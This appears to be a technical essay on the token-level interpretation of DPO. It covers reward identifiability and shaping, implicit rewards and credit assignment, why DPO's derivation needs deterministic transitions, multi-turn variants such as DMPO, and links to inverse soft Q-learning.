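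Their theorem concerns ordinary optimal policies, and its converse is about changes that are safe in every MDP. For one known MDP with an entropy or KL term, there is a sharper result. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. For the token-level problem with a reference policy, their finite-horizon formula becomes

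$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+v(s)-v(sa),$$

where $v$ is any function of the prefix that is zero for complete responses. Each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward, and $v$ is then that reward's soft value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits an earlier version of this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who worked on economic models of choice over time.

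The soft policy carries more information about the reward than the ordinary optimal policy does. In the two-token example, raising the reward of AB from 0 to 0.5 leaves AA as the best response, so the ordinary optimal policy stays the same, but the soft policy changes because its probabilities reflect how much better AA is.

Cao and colleagues use a count to explain what remains undetermined. The example has three prefixes (the prompt, A and B) with two tokens each, so a reward function consists of six numbers. The policy supplies three numbers, one free probability per prefix, which leaves the three soft values free. Preference data also supply three numbers, because there are four response totals and Bradley-Terry comparisons ignore a constant added to all of them. The policy and the preferences thus contain the same amount of information about the reward, and neither shows how a response's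 total divides among its tokens.

Cao and colleagues show that, in other settings, the reward can be identified up to a constant by observing two agents that have the same reward but act under sufficiently different discount factors or transition rules. Another approach is to assume that the reward does not depend on time, but this requires that every state be reachable at one common time step. Neither approach works in the token-level MDP, because it has a single transition rule and no discount, and a prefix with ten response tokens can occur only after ten steps.

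### Theorem 1 and the totals

Summing (7) over a response makes the intermediate potentials cancel, just as the soft values did in (4):

$$\sum_t r'(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(x).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero for complete responses, shaping raises or lowers the total reward of every response to the prompt by the same amount, $\Phi(x)$. For the two-token example, the table gives three rewards that differ only by shaping.

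| Reward | First A | First B | A after A | B after A | Either after B | Total AA | Total AB | Total BA or BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Paid at both tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Log ratio | 0.194 | −0.240 | 0.566 | −1.434 | 0 | 0.760 | −1.240 | −0.240 |

Applying a potential of 1 at A and at B, and 0 elsewhere, to the first row gives the second. The third row uses the soft value as the potential, which lowers every total by 1.240. All three rows give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, which starts with A about 61% of the time. But the reward for B after A is 0 in the first row, −1 in the second and −1.434 in the third, so none of these numbers can show whether annotators object to that particular token.

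Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they are related by (7). They prove (Theorem 1) that every class of equivalent rewards consistent with the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model contains a reward of the form $\beta\log[\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)]$. This follows from (3), because shaping any reward in the class with its soft value $V$ as the potential gives a reward of this form, where $\pi$ is the optimal policy. The shaped reward has soft value zero at every prefix, because shaping by $V$ subtracts $V$ from the original soft values.

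The definition of equivalence must require the potential to be the same for all complete responses. The paper states this condition only in the theorem, where it requires terminal values to be zero. Without the condition, (7) can turn any reward into any other, because prefixes form a tree in which each one has a single parent. For instance, if the reward is zero everywhere and the complete responses AA, AB, BA and BB have potentials of 2, 0, 1 and 1, (7) produces the first row of the table, which has a quite different optimal policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the condition in its definition by setting the potential after the last step to zero.

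Under this condition, the tree structure also makes the converse true. If two token rewards give the same response totals up to a prompt constant, adding up their differences along each prefix gives a potential that relates them. Token-level equivalence is therefore the same as the equivalence that *Direct Preference Optimization* defines for response rewards, which are equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt.

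Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can represent any dense reward function, meaning one that assigns a reward at every token. This holds at the level of equivalence classes, which is enough for finding the optimal policy, but DPO does not necessarily recover the dense reward someone had in mind. The log ratio is the member of the class that credits each token immediately with its effect on everything later. Treating it as the annotators' reward for that token confuses advantage with reward, a mistake Knox and colleagues examined in 2024.

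### "Always" an optimal soft Q-function

Rafailov and colleagues conclude from Lemma 1 that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) repeats this as a proposition. The claim is correct, and its one-line proof treats the logits as $Q$ and defines the reward as $Q(s,a)-V(sa)$.

But the same statement is true of a network with random weights. It is also true of a model trained on preference pairs with the labels swapped, which is optimal for a reward that favours the responses annotators rejected. The statement only requires that some reward exists, which rules out no model, so by itself it can't be evidence that a model has learned anything about human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues note that the reward may be badly behaved, and they go on to ask how to fine-tune the model so that the reward matches what people prefer.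 That match has to come from the preference data.

*LC-ERD* (2026) makes a much stronger claim about models trained only to predict the next token. It recovers an "endogenous reward" from their logits and says that this reward characterises the logical consistency of the training data. But the algebra shows only that, up to shaping, the recovered reward for a token is a constant times its log-probability, so a high reward means only that the model gives the token a high probability. If a model were trained on text with a systematic arithmetic mistake, the mistake would get a high reward.

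A related identity is easy to over-read in the same way. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define a model's outcome reward $r_\theta(y)$ as its total log ratio and prove that, for every prefix $s_t$ of a response,

$$\sum_{i<t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\mid s_t\big].$$

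Writing out the average on the right shows why. The log ratios of the tokens already in the prefix factor out, and the reference probabilities of the remaining tokens cancel against the denominators in $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$. This leaves the sum of $\pi_\theta$'s probabilities over all ways to finish, which is 1. No step depends on training, so the identity holds for any two language models with full support. Yuan and colleagues conclude that any loss built on this log ratio, not only DPO's, makes the model learn a Q-function. This Q-function is for $r_\theta$, the model's own implicit reward. Whether $r_\theta$ agrees with the correctness of an answer depends on the data and on how well training went.

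### When the reward comes only at the end

With no reward before the last token, as in ordinary RLHF, the formula that gave $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$ at the prompt holds at every prefix:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].\tag{8}$$

So $V(s)$ is a forecast of the final reward, averaged over the ways the reference policy might finish the text. The average is exponential, so it gives extra weight to endings with high reward. Each log ratio is the change in this forecast when a token is added, $V(sa)-V(s)$. At the last token, the actual reward replaces $V(sa)$.

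*Q♯* (2025) estimates the forecast by supervised learning. The training target does not change, because (8) involves only the reference policy's completions and the reference stays fixed. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the value of a prompt more directly, by sampling several responses from the reference and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$.

The latter paper mainly considers rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference finishes correctly from prefix $s$ with probability $p$, then (8) becomes

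$$V(s)=\beta\log\big(1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big).$$

With $\beta=1$, a 50% chance of success has a soft value of 0.620 and a 1% chance has a soft value of 0.017. A token that reduces the chance from 50% to 1% gets a log ratio of −0.603, and a later token that reduces it from 1% to zero gets only −0.017. With $\beta=0.1$, the soft values are 0.931 and 0.540, so the same two tokens get −0.391 and −0.540, and the later token now gets the larger penalty. How blame is divided between two mistakes thus depends on $\beta$, the reference policy's ability to recover, and the text.

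At the optimum, each log ratio is the change in the forecast of the response's total reward, even if shaping moves reward from the end to an earlier token. This forecast is the reward so far plus $V(s)$. Moving reward earlier lowers the later soft values by the same amount, so shaping shifts the forecast only by a constant that depends on the prompt.

A low log ratio therefore does not necessarily mean that a word is false. The forecast drops after a true sentence if that sentence leads the reference policy toward bad endings. It may hardly change after a false sentence that the reference policy usually goes on to correct.

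### The credit-assignment demonstration

Credit assignment means working out which steps in a sequence caused a good or bad outcome. Rafailov and colleagues looked for it in a model trained with DPO on the Reddit TL;DR dataset, a set of posts and summaries with human preferences between the summaries. The model was Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took correct summaries of three test posts, added errors to them, and coloured each token by its log ratio.

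In one post, the writer asked for a salary of 38k to 45k and received an offer of 38k for an entry-level job. The altered summary gives the offer as 250k and the job as a management position. The other two posts are about returning to running and choosing a video camera, and the planted errors are "busted knee" and "iPhone". Rafailov and colleagues report that the wrong tokens have noticeably low log ratios in all three cases. In the salary example, the log ratios of the other tokens change little, and the second error stands out even though it follows the first.

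This is what one would expect if the model lowered its forecast at each mistake, and the labels it learned from covered only whole summaries. But the evidence is only three hand-made examples. Rafailov and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative and ask for a larger study, and they do not count how often the method finds or misses an error. A simpler explanation could also account for the result. If tuning only made the reference model's likely tokens likelier and its unlikely tokens rarer, "250k" would also get a low log ratio in a summary of a post about a 38k offer.

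In a later example, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) coloured the tokens of one response pair by their DPO reward and found the rewards nearly uniform, though several wrong tokens in the rejected response did score lower. This is weak evidence against the other three examples, since it is a single pair shown in support of a competing method.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, using only the correctness of the final answers, and scored the steps of new solutions by log ratio. They used each solution's lowest step score to choose among many sampled solutions. This worked better than their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling continuations from it, and needed less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding step labels did not improve the results further. So log ratios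 from a model trained on outcomes alone can contain useful information about steps, at least for picking a good solution.

Locating the errors is harder. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tested this kind of implicit reward on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning. Summing log ratios from the start of the response, which in terms of (8) measures how far the forecast has moved since the prompt, gave an average score of 23.8 out of 100. Summing them within the current step, which measures only that step's change to the forecast, gave 25.4.

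Another result from Yuan and colleagues fits poorly with the Q-function reading. Their models' skill at scoring solutions did not carry over to writing them, and the only model that improved as a policy was the worst scorer. At the exact optimum, the scores and the policy describe the same probabilities, so this discrepancy is a reason to measure the Bellman errors of trained models rather than assume they are small.

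### The soft Bellman equation from the chain rule

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning 2026) arrives at the correspondence in Lemma 1 without starting from reinforcement learning. An energy-based model gives every complete response a score $R(x,y)$ and makes its probability proportional to $e^{R(x,y)}$. An autoregressive model, such as an ordinary language model, chooses one token at a time. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective is an energy-based model whose score is the reward plus the reference log-probability (Blondel and colleagues set $\beta=1$). RLHF is therefore an attempt to fit an autoregressive model to an energy-based one.

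The chain rule of probability converts one into the other. Blondel and colleagues, like Zhang, add up the probabilities of responses that share a prefix and then divide, but they do so one token at a time, starting from the end. If the score is a sum of token rewards, summing over the last token after a prefix $s$ leaves a factor $e^{V(s)}$, where $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}$. Dividing by this factor gives the last token's probability, $e^{r(s,a)-V(s)}$. The distribution over the shortened responses has the same form as before, with $V(s)$ added to the reward of the token that led to $s$, so the same procedure applies one token earlier. At each stage the logit is $q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(sa)$, which is the soft Bellman equation. When Blondel and colleagues add a reference policy and subtract its log-probabilities from the logits, they get the soft Q-function whose $V$ includes the reference policy.

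Their Proposition 1 states that this map from $r$ to $q$ is a bijection and that both models give every response the same probability. With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and responses of length $T$, recovering the implicit rewards from a finished model's logits takes on the order of $KT$ operations, because each token needs only the log-sum-exp at the next prefix. A computer can process all positions in parallel. Computing the logits from the rewards takes on the order of $K^T$ operations, because each value depends on every possible continuation. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a response of 100 tokens, that is about $10^{470}$, so finding the optimal logits for a given reward requires training and approximation.

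Blondel and colleagues also bound the damage from imperfect logits. If $q^*$ holds the exact logits for a reward and $q$ the model's, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{q^*}\,\|\,p_q)\le 2T\max_{s,a}|q^*(s,a)-q(s,a)|.$$

An error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each logit changes the log-sum-exp by at most $\varepsilon$, so it changes each token's log-probability by at most $2\varepsilon$. These errors add up over $T$ tokens, which makes the bound weak for long responses. A maximum error of 0.01 over 500 tokens allows a divergence of 10, so a typical response's probability could be wrong by a factor of about 22,000. The maximum is also taken over all prefixes, including those that almost never occur.

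The experiments use models small enough for exact calculation. One setting has a vocabulary of 8 tokens and responses of length 4, which makes 4,096 possible sequences, and the other has a vocabulary of 4 tokens and responses of length 8, which makes 65,536. Blondel and colleagues trained Transformers with 3,633 or 76,609 parameters on synthetic distributions over these sequences. The energy-based model could attend to the whole sequence, while the autoregressive model could attend only to earlier tokens. Both approached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training.

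They then compared the autoregressive model's logits with those computed from the trained energy-based model through the bijection, after subtracting the mean from the logits at every prefix to remove the free shift. On data with a long tail of rare sequences, the two sets of logits converged. On data concentrated almost entirely on one sequence, the distributions converged but the logits could remain far apart. When one token has nearly all the probability, large changes in the other logits barely affect the distribution, so a good fit to the data is little evidence that the Q-values read from those logits are accurate.

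The equivalence also assumes that the model can represent any function of the prefix and that training finds the best one. Blondel and colleagues point out that an autoregressive model's logit must contain both the token's immediate reward and the soft value of every continuation, which the network has to compute from the prefix alone. They leave open how much harder this is to learn than an energy-based model's score, which is computed from the complete response.

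## Why the derivation needs deterministic transitions

When a language model writes ordinary text, the current prefix and the sampled token fully determine the next prefix. When the model talks to a person or queries a search engine, the reply also becomes part of the prefix, and the model's tokens do not fully determine it. The soft Bellman equation has a version for this case, but the DPO loss does not follow from it.

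### The luck that remains

Suppose the next state $s'$ is random once the model has taken action $a$ at prefix $s$. The soft Q-function then contains an average over the possible next states:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

Equation (1) still gives the optimal policy, because it needs only one fixed Q-value per action. The log ratio is therefore $r(s,a)+\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]-V(s)$. The trouble starts when we add these up along one actual response. The value with a plus sign is now an average over everything that could have happened, while the value with a minus sign belongs to what did happen. They no longer cancel. If we write the log ratio at step $t$ as the soft advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$, equation (4) becomes

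$$\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V(x)-\underbrace{\sum_t\big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]\big)}_{L}.\tag{9}$$

The leftover $L$ comes from randomness in the environment's replies. A term in $L$ is positive when the reply leaves the model in a better position than expected, and negative when the position is worse than expected. With deterministic transitions, every term is zero.

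Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V(x)$ still cancels. The luck does not, because each response had its own encounter with the environment. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's total log ratio minus the rejected one's, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma(\Delta+L_w-L_l),\tag{10}$$

and DPO fits $\sigma(\Delta)$ instead. Xie and colleagues also regard DPO as unsuited to random dynamics.

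Luck averages to zero given what came before it, so more data reduces its effect in learning from demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a reward by maximising the average log-likelihood of an expert's actions. That average is linear in the soft advantages, so over the expert's full distribution the luck drops out and the values telescope. They note that this is only an approximation with a finite set of demonstrations. More data does not remove the effect of luck in DPO, because DPO puts the sum inside a logistic function, and the average of a logistic function differs from the logistic function of the average.

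### A gamble against a safe option

Suppose a prompt has two possible actions, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta=1$. The safe action gives a reward of 1.2. The risky action is followed by a fair coin flip that determines whether the reward is 2 or 0.

The soft Q-values are 1 for the gamble and 1.2 for the safe action, so the optimal policy gambles 45% of the time. The soft value of the prompt is about 1.105, so the log ratios are −0.105 for the gamble and 0.095 for the safe action. For the safe action, the log ratio equals the reward minus 1.105, as (4) requires. For the gamble, the reward minus 1.105 is 0.895 after a win and −1.105 after a loss. These values differ from the log ratio of −0.105 by the luck, +1 and −1.

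Suppose annotators see how each gamble turned out, and we collect unlimited comparisons with the safe action. They prefer a winning gamble to the safe reward 69% of the time and a losing one 23% of the time, which averages to 46.1%. DPO matches this frequency with a log-ratio gap of $\log(0.461/0.539)\approx-0.16$. Part of the problem is that three quarters of the gambles annotators preferred were wins, so chosen responses have good luck on average even though the coin is fair.

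An error of 0.04 is harmless here. The luck in this gamble is symmetric, and for a single choice between two actions, symmetric luck can weaken the fitted preference but can't reverse it. Skewed luck can reverse it, for example when the gamble pays 1.5 with a probability of 95% and −100 otherwise. Its expected reward is then −3.575, so the correct gap is about −4.8 and the optimal policy gambles less than 1% of the time. But annotators see the gamble do slightly better than the safe action in 95% of comparisons, and each loss of 100 counts as only one lost comparison. They prefer the gamble 54.6% of the time, so DPO fits a gap of +0.18.

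These errors arise only if annotators compare outcomes. Regret-based models of preference assume that annotators compare decisions instead. Such an annotator would prefer the fair gamble 45% of the time, and DPO would fit the correct gap.

### What carries over to random environments

Lemma 1, the one-to-one correspondence between rewards and optimal soft Q-functions, does not need determinism. Rafailov and colleagues state it for the deterministic token-level MDP, but in their appendix they use determinism only to write the reward as $Q(s,a)-V(sa)$. With random transitions, we can write $Q(s,a)-\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]$ instead. The rest of the proof requires only that runs are finite and no state recurs. A transcript that has a maximum length and grows with every turn meets both conditions, regardless of who writes each turn.

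The correspondence is now less useful, though, because recovering a reward from a Q-function also requires the probabilities of the environment's replies, which the language model's policy does not contain.

Theorem 1, under which a log ratio can represent any reward, fails for the preferences in the example. When two runs both take the fair gamble and only one wins, annotators prefer the winner 88% of the time. But the model made the same choice in both runs, so their log ratios are equal, which implies a preference of 50%. No policy can match the 88%, because its probability of taking the gamble can't depend on how the coin later lands.

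### Treating chance as a choice

The algebra works again if the environment's text stays in the loss, as if the model had written it. The whole transcript then counts as one response, every token is an action, and equations (1) to (6) apply. But they solve a different problem, in which the model also chooses how the coin lands and incurs a KL penalty for departing from the reference.

Suppose the reference model predicts the coin correctly, at 50% each way. The gamble's soft value in this imaginary problem is about 1.43, the same as for prefix A in the earlier example, where the model did choose the next token. The gamble now looks better than the safe option's 1.2, so the policy takes it 56% of the time. The trained model also gives the coin an 88% chance of landing in its favour. A weaker penalty makes the mistake worse by moving the gamble's apparent value closer to the best case of 2.

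| | Fair coin, 2 or 0 | 95% chance of 1.5, otherwise −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gap to the safe action | −0.20 (gambles 45% of the time) | −4.78 (0.8%) |
| DPO on the model's own choice only | −0.16 (46%) | 0.18 (55%) |
| DPO with the environment's reply in the loss | 0.23 (56%) | 0.25 (56%) |

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains where this optimism comes from. The tutorial attaches an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, with a probability of "yes" proportional to $e^{r(s,a)}$. One then supposes that every answer was yes and infers which actions probably led there. With deterministic transitions, this inference reproduces the soft Bellman equation, up to the choice of reference policy. With random ones, at temperature 1, it gives

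$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb E\big[e^{V(s')}\mid s,a\big].$$

A single excellent outcome can dominate the average of exponentials, even if the other outcomes are likely and terrible. This happens because learning of a success tells us about the environment as well as the actions. Someone who hears that a gamble went well can reasonably conclude that the coin probably landed the right way, but that conclusion is a bad basis for deciding whether to gamble. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), exact inference biases the transitions toward favourable outcomes in this way.

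Rahme and Adams (2019), in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion by a different method. They derive a Bellman equation for the exponentiated value in deterministic problems, then try averaging it over random transitions. The resulting agent acts as if it could choose any transition, subject to a penalty in log probability. In the example, making the coin certain to land on the winning side would incur a penalty of $\log2\approx0.69$ and leave 1.31, which already beats the safe option.

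Levine fixes this by holding the environment's transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. The average of $V(s')$ then replaces the log of the average exponential, so the gamble is worth 1 again.

The same correction appears in Brian Ziebart's work on maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer summarise. Earlier methods selected, from all the behaviour consistent with the data, the one with the greatest entropy over whole trajectories. That entropy adds the randomness of the agent's actions to that of the environment's responses, so an agent with this objective gains from seeking out unpredictable situations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this gain "bonus entropy". Causal entropy counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts.

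In a deterministic environment the second part is zero, so the two kinds of entropy agree, and the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The 2023 derivation of DPO uses this formula with a reference policy added. Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, of what can go wrong when the formula is adapted to a stochastic environment only by multiplying in the transition probabilities. A slow but certain route leads to a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise earns −100. If later rewards are discounted steeply enough, the adapted formula gives the shortcut a higher probability.

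### Where language models meet chance

The same message can draw different replies from different people, or from one person on different days. Search results change, tools time out, and other language models sample their answers. This variation matters in (9) only to the extent that it changes the value of the next prefix. Two result pages that list the same facts in a different order contribute almost no luck, while a page that happens to contain the answer may contribute a lot.

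Much preference data doesn't have this problem. In a typical chat dataset, the prompt is the conversation so far, and annotators compare two candidates for the next message. Both candidates follow the same earlier user turns, and the annotator judges them before anything else can happen. Luck does affect comparisons between whole conversations or whole agent runs.

A deterministic environment can still be unpredictable. The luck is zero as long as the same program in the same situation always prints the same output, even if the model can't predict that output. But if the program reads files that differ from run to run, and nothing in the prompt indicates the difference, the tool's output is random given the model's input.

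### Multi-turn DPO for maths agents

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work through the problem for models that solve maths questions with a Python interpreter. Each action is a complete turn, in which the model reasons and then either writes a program or gives its final answer. The interpreter's output is the environment's response, and a run has at most six turns.

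They solve the penalised problem backward from the last turn and split the reward of a run into three terms: the total log ratio, the soft value of the prompt, and a term they label (C), which is the luck $L$ in (9). They show that, with a probability of at least 90%, the size of $L$ is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next value at each turn. So the luck can build up in long runs. If ten turns each contributed luck with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total would have a standard deviation of about 1.6. The difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, which would make a reward gap of 1 hard to detect.

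For the interpreter, (C) is zero, because the code the model has written so far determines the output. What remains is the DPO loss summed over the tokens that the model wrote. In practice this means masking: the interpreter's output stays in the prefix, where the model can read it, but its log-probabilities do not enter the loss. (The printed version of the loss has the chosen and rejected runs the wrong way round.)

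Substituting the probability of each whole run into the original DPO formula gives the same loss more quickly, but makes the loss look more general than it is. The environment's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference, so they cancel even when the environment is random. The cancellation does not remove the effect of luck, which enters through the reward. In the fair gamble, the coin's probability cancels this way, yet DPO still fits −0.16. Xiong and colleagues therefore restrict the loss to deterministic transitions.

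Their experiments used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on 510,000 worked solutions with tool use. In each of three rounds, the models produced 30 attempts per question. Each training pair combined an attempt whose final answer was correct with one whose final answer was incorrect. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a harder test.

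| Model | Fine-tuned start, GSM8K / MATH | DPO with interpreter output in the loss | DPO with interpreter output masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking was better in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The interpreter is deterministic, so the optimism about chance described above can't explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues think that learning to predict the interpreter's messages harms the model's reasoning, and they mention badly written programs that return long, strange output.

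The masked results come from runs in which the latest model became the reference for the next round. This choice made a larger difference than masking for Gemma-1.1, the only model on which it was tested. With the reference fixed, as the derivation assumes, Gemma-1.1 reached only 79.9% accuracy on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH. So the results support masking, but they do not test the exact objective in the derivation, and none of the experiments used a random environment.

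For random environments, such as conversations with a person or another model, Xiong and colleagues propose estimating the luck and adding it to the loss as a margin for each pair. Equation (10) shows why this would work. For the fair gamble, adding +1 to the margin after a win and −1 after a loss makes the fitted gap exactly −0.2. But computing the luck requires the soft value of each state, which means training a value model first. DPO was appealing because it needed no such model, and Xiong and colleagues concede that direct preference methods become less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning here. They left this algorithm to future work.

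They do prove a result for random transitions with unknown probabilities. Under standard assumptions, the total shortfall from the optimal policy grows more slowly than the number of training rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. The algorithm in the proof fits a reward model and a model of the environment separately, then solves for the best policy. An algorithm can therefore learn from preferences in a random environment, but this guarantee doesn't cover the DPO loss.

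### DMPO and a constraint on visited states

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, that DPO fails over several turns because the normaliser $Z(s)$ depends on the current state and so can't cancel. But they use the one-step formula, which has the immediate reward in the exponent where the soft Q-value should be. With the soft Q-value, the state-dependent terms cancel in a deterministic environment for any number of turns, as (4) shows.

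Their remedy changes the penalty. Instead of comparing the two policies' choices at each state, they compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of steps that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. If this could be any distribution at all, the best one would be

$$d^*(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

with one constant $Z$ for all states. A longer run collects more copies of $\log Z$, so Shi and colleagues also normalise each run's discounted reward for length, after which the constants cancel. The transition probabilities cancel between the policy and the reference, as before. The result, DMPO, is the DPO loss with a weight on turn $t$ of a run with $T$ turns:

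$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With three turns and $\gamma=0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, they approach 1, 0.67 and 0.33, which are still unequal, so no choice of discount factor turns multi-turn DMPO into ordinary DPO.

The derivation wrongly assumes that the occupancy measure can be chosen freely. An agent can't visit the state after a winning coin flip more often than the state after a losing one, yet the formula for $d^*$ gives the winning state more weight if it earns more reward. Levine describes the same mistake of assuming that the agent controls chance. The formula can also fail when transitions are deterministic. In the two-token example, with a discount close to 1, it would require the model to write a second token after A about four times as often as it writes A.

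Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable and present DMPO as a good approximation. They also claim that in changing environments "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective". This is fair for losses that use only the two models' probabilities, but too strong in general, because a loss with the correct luck margin would have the right optimum.

The DMPO experiments used three text-based simulators: WebShop (online shopping), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household tasks). Expert runs served as the chosen responses and a fine-tuned model's own runs as the rejected ones. When the rejected runs were noisy, with repeated actions or meaningless words, DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two base models. Its gains were between 0.005 and 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the larger of its two losses was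 0.041. With cleaner data and Llama-2-7B-Chat, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop, against 0.698 for ETO, an earlier method that alternates exploration with DPO training. On familiar ScienceWorld tasks, DMPO scored 0.724 and ETO 0.685.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of randomness in the environment, because no experiment varied it. A simpler explanation that fits better is that giving less weight to late turns limits the damage from long stretches of useless text, which would also help in a deterministic simulator. DPO's performance dropped quickly as the noisy rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's held up, and a smaller $\gamma$ worked best on noisy data.

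### The 2024 paper's hopes for agents

Rafailov and colleagues end with possible uses of the token-level view, including agents that browse the web before answering a question and receive user feedback on the final answer. They write that DPO on complete runs "could learn optimal exploration behaviour". Their derivation supports this for an environment that always gives the same reply to the same history. On the live web, the luck term matters most for exploration, because exploring means taking actions with uncertain results, and its value is an average over those results. DPO can overestimate or underestimate that average when the replies are masked, and tends to overestimate it when they are included in the loss.

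They also suggest extending DPO to trees of conversations, where several continuations branch from the same point. This would remove some of the luck, because two branches share every user reply before the split, and those replies cancel along with the prompt. Replies after the split don't cancel. Stopping the comparison at the model's next message would exclude them, but then the label has to reflect how the rest of the conversation is likely to go.

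The derivation better supports their proposal to train a language model together with the image generator it writes prompts for. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it in many random steps. Rafailov and colleagues treat each refined image as an action, which makes the policy random and the transitions deterministic. If both models are trained, the generator's randomness is part of the policy and has its own log ratios. If only the language model is trained, that randomness becomes part of the environment, and the luck term returns.

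## Inverse soft Q-learning and what DPO shares with it

Rafailov and colleagues describe token-level DPO as "a general inverse Q-learning algorithm". That description places DPO among methods, mostly from robotics, that learn from human behaviour or judgements and rearrange the Bellman equation to express the reward in terms of a policy or Q-function. The DPO derivation does the same, but it can then cancel value terms that several of the other methods have to learn.

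### From demonstrations to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, usually an expert's demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and learns a policy that earns it. The simpler alternative is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's next action and, for a language model, is supervised fine-tuning. A cloned policy can drift into situations that the expert never met, where the demonstrations give no guidance. A reward can still guide the learner there, provided it can practise in the environment.

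Demonstrations alone don't determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every policy equally good. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning therefore looks for a reward that separates the expert from other policies, and sets this up as a game:

$$\max_r\Big\{\mathbb E_{\rho_E}[r]-\psi(r)-\max_\pi\big(\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}[r]+H(\pi)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, $H(\pi)$ is the learner's entropy, and $\psi(r)$ is a penalty on the reward, called the regulariser. One player adjusts the reward to favour the expert's behaviour over the learner's, and the other responds with the policy that maximises reward plus entropy. Solving the game directly requires a full reinforcement-learning run for every change in the reward. Later methods alternate small updates to the reward and the policy, but this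 adversarial training is often unstable.

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later applied the alternating approach to language models, training a token-level reward model and a policy in turn on expert solutions to maths and coding problems. Updating the reward exactly would require an average over all possible responses, weighted by the exponential of their reward. *rePIRL* estimates this average from the current policy's responses, with weights that correct for the difference between the policy's distribution and the reward-weighted one.

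### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, turned the game into a single maximisation. The Bellman equation normally gives the Q-function for a known reward. Solved for the reward, it becomes

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a].\tag{11}$$

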